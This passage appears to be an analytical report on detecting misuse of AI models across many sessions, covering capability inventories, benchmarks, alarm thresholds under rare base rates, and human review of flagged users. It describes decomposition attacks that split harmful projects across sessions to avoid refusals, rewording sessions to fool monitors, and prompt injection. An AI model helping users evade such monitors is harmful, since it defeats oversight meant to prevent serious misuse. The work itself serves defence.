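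The shape of an attack may therefore give a faint early signal, but the study included no harmless conversations, so it cannot show whether the signal distinguishes attackers from anyone else. A scientist who moves steadily from background reading to a laboratory problem might follow just as direct a path. The finding about length matters more because it could affect other studies. In the DeepContext test, the typical attack lasted seven turns and the typical harmless conversation four, so length may have helped that detector too. Length could also help a detector that scores whole histories if its developer compared long records of banned users with short records of ordinary ones.

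None of the three detectors carries information from one conversation to the next. If a user puts each part of a project into a new conversation, DeepContext starts with an empty memory each time, and TurnGate may never receive enough information in one conversation to classify it as sufficient.

A developer could extend these detectors by saving their results. It could keep a user's most suspicious conversations in a buffer, as Brown and colleagues do with messages, and have a model judge them together. Or it could save DeepContext's memory at the end of each conversation and load it at the start of the next. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest monitoring this memory, a list of 2,048 numbers, in place of large text logs. Under a 30-day limit on stored conversations, the developer could keep the memory for longer but would have to delete a buffer of messages. However, a human reviewer can't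 check whether a flag was fair by reading 2,048 numbers. The longest conversation in the test also had only 49 turns, far fewer than a regular user might have in a year.

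## Tracking the dangerous capabilities a user has gathered

Methods that score a user's history depend on how suspicious the messages look, and a careful user can make their messages look ordinary. A capability inventory is a running list of the components of a harmful project that a user has already obtained from the AI system, whatever reasons they gave for asking.

Isak and Dressman designed Magnet, a detector that tracks the dangerous capabilities a user has gathered. They argue that if a developer relies on stated intent, a user needs only one good cover story to avoid detection. Outputs are harder to disguise, because a working program does the same thing whether the person who requested it claimed to be a student or admitted to being a criminal. The developer should therefore check whether a user has collected the parts of something harmful, and treat what the user seems to want as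 a separate signal. Separating the two also lets the developer set different alarm levels for trusted and untrusted users.

An older proposal, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), measures the same thing on a continuous scale. It would limit how much a whole collection of answers can increase someone's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. To apply that limit, a developer has to make assumptions about what the person believed beforehand. Magnet avoids this by recording only whether the user has obtained each component.

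### How the inventory works

Magnet has four steps:

1. Experts break each harmful project $T$ into the set of components it requires, $R_T$.
2. After session $j$, a language model examines the assistant's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks every listed component 1 if the outputs supplied it and 0 if they did not. The result is a vector $v_j$.
3. The system joins the vectors with a logical OR, so that a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it: $V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$.
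4. It raises an alarm if the user has obtained a large enough fraction $\theta$ of the components of any one project:

$$\frac{|V \cap R_T|}{|R_T|} \ge \theta.$$

Suppose a project has five components, A to E, and the developer sets $\theta$ at 60%.

| Session | What the outputs supplied | Vector (A B C D E) | Inventory so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 0 0 0 0 | A | 20% |
| 2 | Help with planning a holiday | 0 0 0 0 0 | A | 20% |
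| 3 | A again, and C | 1 0 1 0 0 | A, C | 40% |
| 4 | D | 0 0 0 1 0 | A, C, D | 60%: alarm |

The inventory stayed the same after the holiday questions and after the second copy of A. A user therefore can't lower the total by sending harmless messages or waiting. The alarm is also easy to interpret because it shows a reviewer that the user has three of the five components of a named project.

An inventory that never loses an entry accumulates mistakes. Suppose the language model wrongly marks each of the five components in one session out of 1,000, and its errors are independent. After 500 harmless sessions, each component has about a 39% chance of being in the inventory by mistake, and the inventory has about a 31% chance of containing at least three of them. A developer could reduce these errors by checking each new entry again before adding it, which would add little work because new entries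 are rare.

### How Isak and Dressman tested it

Isak and Dressman first checked whether splitting a harmful project between sessions gets more help from a model. They tested nine models on two harms, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary device, both far smaller in scale than catastrophic misuse. An expert divided each project into parts in advance, and the researchers submitted the parts in one request, over several turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions. They ran each combination of model, harm and method 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. They counted an attack as successful if the outputs met at least half of the criteria on a scoring list.

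The average success rate was 18.7% when the project was made as one request, 26% when it was divided within one conversation and 37.4% when it was divided across sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions. But dividing the project made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol met none of the criteria for the incendiary device in any run. Some models therefore refuse even the separate parts, but a developer can't count on this for every harm.

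The researchers tested detection on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. The harmless ones came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from attacks that had failed. They compared Magnet with a detector that judged each session alone and another that compressed the history to 20 messages, similar to the buffer of suspicious messages described earlier. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge the scenarios.

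They ranked the detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot score well by flagging everyone or almost no one. F1 also depends on the share of attacks in the test, because precision depends on it. Misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) does not use F1.

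Isak and Dressman's percentages match whole numbers of scenarios if exactly half of the 336 were attacks. Assuming that split, we can calculate the counts and Magnet's precision.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 168) | False alarms (of 168) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 75 | 3 | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 121 | 7 | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
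| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The two detectors that used the whole history each caught over 45 more attacks than the one that judged sessions separately, which is strong evidence for keeping a history, at least in these two domains. The evidence that an inventory is the best way to keep it is much weaker, because Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that used a compressed history. Even if Magnet caught every attack that the other detector caught and five more, chance would produce a split that uneven between two equally good detectors about one time in 16. If each caught some attacks that the other missed, the evidence would be weaker still.

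The test also suits Magnet in two ways. First, it counted an attack as successful if the attack met half of a list of criteria, which is similar to Magnet's rule of raising an alarm when a user has a set fraction of a list of components. Second, it counted failed attacks as harmless. If a detector flagged someone who tried and failed to build a phishing kit, the test would have counted that as a false alarm, even though a developer would probably want to know about that person.

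### The repetition test

The compressed history has 20 places, so Isak and Dressman expected that many copies of one suspicious message could push out the other parts of an attack. To test this, they copied the messages of one session in each of 100 attacks and measured recall.

| Copies of the session | Compressed history | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
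| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed history does much worse than Magnet at 20 and 25 copies, as predicted. But it equals Magnet at five, comes within a point of it at ten and beats it by nine points at fifteen. Magnet's figures also vary more than its design should allow. It joins vectors with OR, so extra copies cannot remove a component, yet its recall fell from 73% to 62%. The language model probably marked components inconsistently from one run to the next. If so, differences of about ten points in this table could be noise, though the compressed history's fall at 20 copies is probably real.

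The paper also contradicts itself about benign traffic. According to its introduction, the compressed detector loses discriminative power when benign sessions dilute the attack. But when Isak and Dressman added benign sessions step by step, all the detectors were relatively unaffected. Their measurements support the claim about large numbers of copies but not the one about dilution.

### Following intent across sessions

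Isak and Dressman contrast Magnet with CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for detecting attacks spread over many sessions. Its author, Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, defends the opposite approach, which is to look for intent in the user's prompts. His argument is that a user's goal $G$ shapes the prompts $X$, the prompts shape the agent's actions $Y$, and the actions shape the logs $Z$. Each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any:

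$$G \to X \to Y \to Z \quad\text{implies}\quad I(G;X) \ge I(G;Y) \ge I(G;Z).$$

Here $I(G;X)$ is the mutual information between the goal and the prompts, which measures how much knowing the prompts reduces uncertainty about the goal. If the inequality holds, a detector that uses only the model's outputs has less evidence than one that uses the prompts.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that the user's goal influences the agent's actions only through the prompts. That assumption fails when the agent opens the user's own files, which may reveal a great deal about the goal even if the prompt is only a bland instruction to finish the work in a folder. Even where the assumption holds, the inequality is about the information in the prompts, which a detector may be unable to extract if the user gives a false explanation. The inequality also leaves out harm, since a user whose dangerous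 goal is obvious has gained nothing from the model if it has refused every request.

CSTM-Bench has two sets of 54 artificial scenarios about workplace agents, such as customer-support assistants. Each set has 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, for example a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. In the second set, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the suspicious sessions so that each looked like authorised work, but kept details such as file paths and web addresses. Azarafrooz had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the scenarios in three ways.

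| What the model judged | Attacks found, first set (of 26) | Attacks found, reworded set (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, resembling attacks (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| All the messages in order | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The first two methods lost nearly half of their detections after rewording. Azarafrooz attributes this to the model accepting the new framing, which supports Isak and Dressman's point that prompts are easy to disguise. An inventory might have lost fewer detections, because the reworded sessions still contained requests for the same things, but Isak and Dressman did not try Magnet on these scenarios.

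The selection of 50 messages did best, and it works differently from the compressed history that Magnet beat. Isak and Dressman's version keeps the messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. Azarafrooz's keeps those that depart most from permitted use. He fits a bell-shaped distribution, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to the embeddings of sentences that comply with the agent's policy, and scores a new message with embedding $x$ as

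$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The system selects each message whose score exceeds a threshold. If it selects more than 50, it merges similar messages, starting with identical ones. Twenty-five copies of one message would then become a single entry, so the weakness that Isak and Dressman found in the repetition test probably does not apply to the detector they criticised.

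Azarafrooz asks readers to treat all his figures as directional. Each set has only 26 attacks, so the margins of error are wider than most of the differences between methods. He used models from one company both to write the disguises and to judge them, and did not refine the instructions for either task. His detector also needs a description of normal use. A company can write one for a customer-support agent, but people use a general chatbot for almost anything, so few requests would count as abnormal. A developer could perhaps write such a description for a customer with verified access, using the purpose the customer gave when applying for access.

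Pramod and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between judging content and judging actions, though only within single transcripts. They had two versions of one monitor examine each conversation up to the current message, one judging the intent behind the tasks taken together and the other judging the agent's latest action. On split tasks the two were almost equal, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On prompt injections, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent opens, such as an email, the version judging intent did about as well as guessing (0.521), while the version judging actions was nearly perfect (0.985).

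The result on split tasks is the relevant one for finding dangerous users, and it shows no advantage for actions. Prompt injection also creates a problem for an inventory, because components gathered by an outside attacker would go into the record of the innocent person whose agent was hijacked.

Refusals could also add false entries to the inventory. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the split-task transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, at a setting meant to flag no more than 10% of harmless transcripts. If the model that fills the inventory made the same mistake, it would list components the user had asked for but never received.

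### Components that an inventory misses

Magnet can find only the projects that experts have listed. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, in which antivirus software looks for known malicious programs and misses new ones. Experts need a long time to add more projects, and the results depend on how finely they divide each project into components. A component as broad as "can grow cells" would match many biologists, while one that specifies a single technique would miss a user who achieves the same end by another route.

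A complete and accurate list of what a biological weapon requires would help anyone who wanted to build one, so a developer would have to keep it secret. Outside researchers would then struggle to check whether the list was complete, or whether it would flag the ordinary work of a university department.

An inventory also covers only what one system has supplied. Suppose a trained microbiologist already knows how to do A, B and C and asks Claude only about D and E. The inventory shows two of the five components and raises no alarm, although this user now has all five. A novice who obtained A, B and C from Claude would set off the alarm while still lacking D and E. The inventory therefore measures uplift more than danger, and it is best at detecting the people who need the most help. A developer could partly correct for this by also recording components that users show they already have, for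 instance when they upload their own results, but Magnet ignores the user's side of the conversation.

Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses a single user ID and leave attackers with several accounts to future work. Mistakes in linking accounts severely distort an inventory. If one person obtains A and C on one account and D on another, neither account reaches 60%. If five colleagues who share a login each ask about a different component, the joint account reaches 100%, though none has more than a fifth of the project.

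Brown and colleagues' monitor groups similar requests from different accounts, which partly addresses the problem of users who divide their work among accounts. They found that the parts of a divided cyberattack tend to share subtle features that come from its objective, so the monitor can place them in the same group. A developer could keep an inventory for each group as well as for each user. But a group can also contain unrelated people, and adding up their components would overstate what any one of them has, as it does when people share a login.

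### Specialists who gather the same components

The most serious objection to capability inventories is that a legitimate specialist needs many of the same components as an attacker. A security tester asks for phishing pages because clients pay for simulated attacks, and a vaccine researcher needs to grow the virus the vaccine targets. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that recognising a capability is not enough to justify treating an attacker's request differently from an ordinary user's request for the same thing.

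The problem grows with time because an inventory includes every component a user has ever obtained. Suppose a specialist's normal work gives them a 5% chance each month of obtaining each of the five components, independently of the others. The chance that they have at least three is about 2% after three months, 42% after a year and 97% after three years. Almost every long-standing customer in the field would eventually trigger the alarm. Isak and Dressman's test couldn't reveal this because its harmless cases did not include a group of working specialists.

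One remedy is to let components expire. If the developer deleted each one after three months, the specialist would have only about a 2% chance of triggering the alarm at any given moment. Over the twelve such periods in three years, though, the chance of at least one alarm would still be about 25%. Like the fading risk scores described earlier, expiry would also miss a patient attacker. It would understate the danger too, because someone who learned a technique in January still knows it in December. Expiry makes more sense for components that lose their value, such as a stolen password that the owner has since changed, than for knowledge.

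Weighting the components is more promising. Magnet counts them equally, so three common ones trigger an alert and a single rare one does not. Suppose A, B and C are each 1.5 times as common among dangerous users as among legitimate ones, while E is 100 times as common. If the components were independent, having A, B and C would multiply the odds that a user is dangerous by about 3.4 ($1.5^3$), and having E alone would multiply them by 100. With weights, the developer would investigate the user with E before the user with A, B and C. Isak and Dressman suggest dynamic weights as future work. To set them, a developer would need to sample its own customers and count how often legitimate specialists obtain each component, alone and in combination.

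The developer can also account for a user's verified purpose. If a laboratory has approval for vaccine work that requires A, B and C, the developer can raise the alarm only for D or E. This would prevent false alarms for most vetted specialists, but not for independent researchers who can't get verified. An approved insider would set off the alarm only by obtaining something outside the approved work.

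## Setting the alarm threshold when dangerous users are rare

Scoring a user's history and counting the components they have gathered both give the developer a number for each user. The developer then has to decide how high that number must be before it acts. A threshold that works well in a test can produce almost nothing but false alarms in real traffic, because dangerous users are far rarer there.

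Magnet, the detector that keeps an inventory of what a user has obtained, is a good example. The recall $R$ of 75% and F1 of 84% that Isak and Dressman report imply a precision $P$ of about 95.5%. If exactly half of their test cases were attacks, the false-positive rate was

$$f=R\times\frac{1-P}{P}\approx 3.6\%.$$

Now suppose a developer runs the detector on one million users, of whom 10 are dangerous. It finds 7 or 8 of the 10 and also flags about 35,700 legitimate users, so only about one flag in 4,800 is correct. The detector has the same recall and false-positive rate as it did in the test, but the base rate of dangerous users is lower.

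The figure of 10 in a million is an assumption, since nobody knows the real base rate. The next table shows the same calculation for two other base rates and for the test itself.

| Dangerous users per million | Dangerous users found | Legitimate users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (as in the test) | 375,000 | 17,900 | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 35,700 | 1 in 49 |
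| 10 | 7.5 | 35,700 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 35,700 | 1 in 48,000 |

The number of false alarms barely changes across the last three rows, because nearly all users are legitimate in each. Even if one user in 1,000 were dangerous, a rate that seems far too high for catastrophic misuse, 48 flags in 49 would be wrong.

If 10 users in a million are dangerous, the detector can wrongly flag only 7 or 8 legitimate users per million for half of its flags to be right. Magnet's test was much too small to measure a rate that low. It had 168 harmless cases, if the set was evenly split, so a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 0.6%. A developer would need to test about 400,000 harmless users, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough. Magnet's false alarm rate of 3.6% is also uncertain, since it comes from six false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be from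 1.3% to 7.6%, or between 13,000 and 76,000 false flags per million users.

A detector's own estimate of how likely a user is to be dangerous can mislead in the same way. After Brown and colleagues trained Llama Guard on split tasks, they used Platt scaling to adjust its scores to the mix of harmful and harmless messages in their data. A developer has to make a similar adjustment for its own traffic. If a model trained on data that was half dangerous gives a user a 90% chance of being dangerous, the likelihood ratio is 9. At a base rate of 10 in a million, that user's chance of being dangerous is about 1 in 11,000.

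### Adding a second check

A developer can reduce false alarms by running a second, more expensive check on the users the first check flags. Suppose the second check has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Dangerous | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first check | 7.5 | 35,714 |
| Flagged by both checks | 6.75 | 357 |

About 7 dangerous users now remain among some 360 legitimate ones, so roughly one flagged user in 54 is dangerous. That is nearly 90 times better than one in 4,800, and the developer ran the expensive second check on fewer than 4% of its users. But recall is lower, because anyone the first check misses never reaches the second. Together, the two checks catch 67.5% of the dangerous users.

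Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, recommended this arrangement to the US Senate for finding terrorists in government data. The first stage would accept many false alarms to miss few people, and later stages would be more accurate and more intrusive. Investigators would also trace the contacts of each terrorist they found, which could reveal people an earlier stage had missed. An AI developer could do this with a network of accounts, but not with a person working alone. Taipale thought that attacks large enough to threaten national security, including those with biological weapons, would generally still need some organisation. If so, tracing contacts would fail in fewer cases, though an AI system that gives one person as much help as a team would weaken his assumption.

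The calculation above also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Real checks tend to err on the same people. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users are researchers in biosecurity and similar fields. The first check flags 80% of them and 2.8% of everyone else, and the second would flag 60% of them and 0.4% of everyone else. Averaged over all legitimate users, the false-positive rates are still 3.6% and 1%. But now the number of legitimate users who fail both checks is

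$$8{,}000\times 0.6+27{,}700\times 0.004\approx 4{,}900,$$

instead of 357. Only about one flag in 730 is right, and nearly all of the people wrongly flagged are researchers. A developer who knew only the average error rates would expect a workload about fourteen times too small.

A second check can repeat the first check's false positives when both rely on the same evidence. If the first model flags a vaccine researcher for asking how to grow a virus, a larger model given the same questions may well flag them too. A second check is more useful if it draws on new evidence, such as the purpose a laboratory stated when it applied for verified access. The developer should also measure the second check's false-positive rate on people the first check has already flagged, since it will be applied only to them.

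When a developer repeats the same check, fewer people are wrongly flagged in total if the mistakes fall on the same users each time. A false-positive rate of 3.6% a month would reach 35% of legitimate users within a year if each month's errors were independent. If the same people trigger the alarm every month, the share stays at 3.6%, but those people are flagged repeatedly. A public letter from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, warned that monthly screening of Americans with 99.9% accuracy could wrongly identify 3 million people a year. In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) objected that errors in different months were unlikely to be independent, so the figure could be as much as ten times too high.

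### Weighing misses against false alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous users and flags more legitimate ones. One way to choose is to put a cost on each kind of error. If there are $n_D$ dangerous and $n_L$ legitimate users, a miss costs $C_M$ and a false alarm costs $C_F$, the expected cost is

$$n_D(1-R)\,C_M+n_L\,f\,C_F.$$

The developer calculates this for each possible threshold and picks the threshold that gives the lowest value. As Jensen and colleagues note, the best threshold depends on both these costs and how rare dangerous cases are, so a threshold that suits a balanced test will not suit real traffic.

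Suppose a false alarm costs $100 in reviewers' time and disruption to the user. Suppose also that each missed dangerous user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $20 billion catastrophe that a flag would have prevented, so a miss costs $2 million on average. The next table compares three settings of one detector, again with 10 dangerous users in a million. The middle setting uses Magnet's figures, and I invented the figures for the other two.

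| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Dangerous users missed | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Legitimate users flagged | 1,000 | 35,700 | 100,000 |
| Expected cost if a catastrophe costs $1 billion | **$0.7 million** | $3.8 million | $10.1 million |
| Expected cost if it costs $20 billion | $12.1 million | **$8.6 million** | $12.0 million |
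| Expected cost if it costs $100 billion | $60.1 million | $28.6 million | **$20.0 million** |

Each valuation makes a different setting the cheapest. If the catastrophe is valued above about $900 billion, the cheapest policy would be to review all one million users, at a cost of $100 million. The assumed chance of 1 in 10,000 matters just as much, because raising it tenfold has the same effect as raising the value of the catastrophe tenfold. Two people who agree on how a detector performs could therefore still disagree a hundredfold about how many users it should flag. The calculation is useful mainly because a developer has to state these guesses openly to do it. However, it assumes that the hundred-thousandth false alarm is no worse than the first, and a company that investigated a tenth of its customers would probably lose many of them.

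Reviewers' time often sets a tighter limit. If a team can review 500 cases a month, the 35,700 flags from the middle setting would take almost six years. A random 500 of those flags would include about 0.1 dangerous users on average. This is 21 times as many as in a random 500 from the whole million, but the team would most likely find none. The two independent checks described earlier leave about 364 cases, which the team could review in a month.

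Developers can make better use of reviewers' limited time by ranking users instead of sorting them into two groups. Jensen and colleagues criticise opponents of data mining for assuming that a detector gives only a yes or a no. If each user has a score, reviewers can start with the highest and stop when their time runs out. But with a fixed quota of 500 users a month, reviewers will investigate 500 people even when no user is dangerous.

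### Different thresholds for different responses

The same costs give a rule for a single user. A response is worthwhile if the odds that the user is dangerous exceed the harm it would do to a legitimate user divided by the harm it would prevent:

$$\frac{P(D)}{P(L)}>\frac{C_F}{C_M}.$$

If a miss still costs $2 million, another 10-cent automated check is worthwhile when the odds that a user is dangerous are at least 1 to 20 million, so the developer could run it on everyone. A $100 review requires odds of at least 1 to 20,000, and a suspension that costs a legitimate user $5,000 in lost work requires at least 1 to 400. Reporting someone to the police can do much more harm to an innocent person, so it needs an even higher threshold.

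Users who fail both independent checks have odds of about 1 to 53 of being dangerous, so the rule, applied mechanically, would allow the developer to suspend all 364 of them, although about 357 are innocent. A person could review all the cases first for about $36,000, which would be cheaper and fairer. The rule should therefore compare suspension with the next-best response, not just with doing nothing.

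Many people would object to those suspensions even if no review were possible, because they would punish hundreds of innocent people to stop a few guilty ones. Even defenders of data mining would limit what a match can be used for. Taipale would let a match prompt further screening or investigation, but never cause serious consequences automatically. Senator, in *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications*, likewise writes that a person should normally analyse a match and that nobody should rely on it for consequential action.

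Courts have tolerated high error rates when the response is limited. Taipale cites *United States v. Lopez*, a 1971 case in which a federal court overturned the conviction but approved using a behavioural profile to select airline passengers for searches. Only 6% of the people searched were armed. The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar approach to automated analysis of airline passenger data. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the court acknowledged a "fairly substantial number" of false positives and held that the system's appropriateness essentially depended on people properly checking the results. The campaign group EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* points out that five out of six people flagged were wrongly identified, according to the European Commission's own figures. One correct flag in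 six is still far better than one in 54, perhaps partly because the passenger system also looks for serious crime, which is much more common than terrorism.

### The dispute over finding terrorists in bulk data

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. Harper (2007), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the Senate that this would require massive amounts of data about Americans' purchases, communications and travel, and would expose people to investigation for lawful behaviour. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), which he had written with IBM data scientist Jeff Jonas and published a month earlier, makes the full case. It argues that such searches would fail for two related reasons.

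One problem is a shortage of examples. Banks can train a fraud detector on thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks are rare and each is different. They argue that searching for unusual behaviour instead would not help, because almost everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist can try to act normally.

The other is the base rate. Jonas and Harper imagine a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 patients and send nearly 3 million healthy people for biopsies. Terrorists are much rarer than that. Investigating millions of innocent people would also take officers away from real leads. Two of the September 11 hijackers were already known to the authorities, and Jonas and Harper think investigators could have found them, and perhaps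 others, through shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards.

Jonas and Harper's main practical example is Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. Soon after the September 11 attacks, he searched his records for people with certain characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, and listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stress that more than 99% of the people on the list were not hijackers, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how. Still, one person in 240 on the list was a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million American residents, so hijackers were more than 60,000 times as common on the list as in the population. This is weak evidence that such a search could predict attackers, because Asher chose the characteristics with hindsight.

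In his reply, Taipale accepts the arithmetic. In his own example, a test that is 99.9% accurate finds 2,997 of 3,000 terrorists in a population of 300 million and wrongly flags about 300,000 other people. He disputes the assumption that the government would run one test on everybody and then treat every match as a suspect. He also thinks investigators can look for more common activities that precede an attack, such as identity theft, weapons purchases and the use of front companies, and combine the results. Jensen and colleagues showed in an earlier simulation that repeated passes and information about links between people could greatly improve accuracy, but they called their model extremely simple and did not present it as a defence of any real system.

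The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Taipale quotes an earlier blog post in which Jonas called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which of hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas to investigate first. Jonas and Harper object mainly to using it to create suspects from the general population. An AI developer that searches all its users is doing the same thing, so their objection applies directly. The reply about several stages holds only to the extent that the later checks add new information.

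Requests to an AI system can nevertheless be much more specific evidence than the records debated in 2006. Jonas and Harper note that the hijackers had driving licences, bank accounts and cars registered in their own names, and that one was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. Millions of people leave the same records, so each record has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Unlike a plane ticket, which shows only where someone is going, a request to diagnose a failed rocket launch shows what they are trying to do. Senator observes that commercial transaction data is often neither useful nor appropriate for security work, while data gathered for security purposes is often both. A developer's logs fall somewhere in between, because customers create them for their own purposes but they can contain the dangerous work itself.

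Acting normally is also harder for someone who needs the AI system's help. A terrorist could carry out an attack after buying only ordinary things, but a user who asks only for ordinary help with chemistry gets nothing more than that. Users can partly get around this by splitting a dangerous task into requests that each look ordinary, and someone who needs little help can avoid revealing much.

The shortage of examples remains a serious problem, worse for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts provide many examples of the lesser crimes that might precede a severe cyberattack, the kind of evidence Taipale had in mind. No comparable public collection exists for biological weapons, so developers must rely more on experts' lists and simulated attackers.

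Jonas and Harper also propose a test for when a pattern justifies an investigation, based on *Terry v. Ohio*, a US Supreme Court case about a police officer who watched men repeatedly pass a shop window. The behaviour must fit a pattern of planning a crime and must not fit any common pattern of lawful behaviour. The constitutional rule restricts the police, not private companies, but the test is still useful. Running commands across a hospital's network and then disabling its backups would probably justify an investigation under this test, unless the hospital had hired the user. Months of questions about growing a virus would not, because virologists ask such questions too. Moving the threshold cannot separate the attacker from the virologist, so the developer needs information that the score does not include.

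## Reviewing a flagged user whose intent cannot be seen

After a detector flags a user, a reviewer has to find out what the user was doing and, if possible, why, though logs are much better evidence of actions than of motives.

OpenAI has outlined how it reviews users who may be planning violence. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, because automated systems may miss "intent or nuance". These reviewers can conclude that the user broke the rules or may carry out an attack, send the case for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. In the most serious cases, investigators rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. Users can appeal.

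Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, describes a similar sequence. The team gets leads from its own tools, intelligence partners and public sources. It then works out what the user was doing and how, and identifies who was responsible "where the evidence allows". The sequence includes no step for establishing the user's intent. OpenAI's reviewers do ask whether someone may commit violence, but this is easier to judge for a person who has threatened a neighbour than for a scientist who studies viruses.

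### From an alarm to a finding

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research, which means genetically altering an organism to give it a new or stronger property. They planned to work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked every exchange related to the request. Its staff investigated anyway because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

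A reviewer begins by assembling the relevant history. In this case, the history led from one application to the platform, described earlier, that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developers had also built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A fuller history can instead make a user look less alarming. When Anthropic investigated a Russia-based group writing software for attack drones, it linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight contained only ordinary freelance work. This helped it conclude that the group was a small team of freelancers and not a Russian state body, although the drone software was just as dangerous either way.

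The reviewer should then write down the rival explanations before looking for more evidence, because a reviewer with only one explanation in mind tends to find support for it. At least three explanations fit the chikungunya application. The entries below are rough judgements of how well each finding fits each explanation.

| What Anthropic found | Civilian medical research | Defensive military research | Weapons programme |
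|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden access from a country where Claude is unavailable | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| A route to another model when Claude refuses | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Work planned at a military institute | Less likely | Expected | Expected |
| An application for scientific funding | Expected | Expected | Possible, perhaps as cover |

The military institute is evidence against purely civilian research, but armies also develop vaccines, so it does little to show whether the work is defensive or offensive. A reviewer needs evidence that would be expected under one explanation but not another. Work on a device for spreading the virus would point strongly to a weapon, and Anthropic gives such devices as an example of clearly dangerous activity. Plans for a vaccine trial would point away from one. Further questions from the user about the virus would add little, because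 they would be expected under all three explanations.

A specialist can tell the reviewer whether an experiment is routine. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments in Anthropic's biology cases were basic biology, according to the Greek news report *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* (Dnews). He said researchers often study naturally occurring mutations to learn how they affect a virus.

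Two people who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, spoke of "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight". Andersen works on viruses himself, so his view is more useful on whether the experiments were unusual, but Anthropic withheld many of the details he would need to judge them. None of the three could know what the scientists intended. A reviewer would therefore do better to ask a specialist how many honest laboratories do this kind of work than to ask whether the user seems dangerous.

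Finally, the reviewer should record a separate level of confidence for each conclusion. There is strong evidence that the platform evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and strong evidence of what the applicants proposed to do, but no strong evidence of their purpose. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz. The company banned the accounts anyway, explaining that it had erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences.

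That decision was based on how much harm a mistake could do, and it is not further evidence that the scientists were guilty. If the developer's files record only the ban, a later investigator may take it as proof of guilt, and the developer may train a classifier on the scientists' accounts as examples of misuse. Weber's remark already went further than Anthropic's finding. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, similarly described the roughly 35 research efforts from Anthropic's 30-day search as potentially concerning, although the company had called most of them ordinary civilian science.

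### The five biology cases

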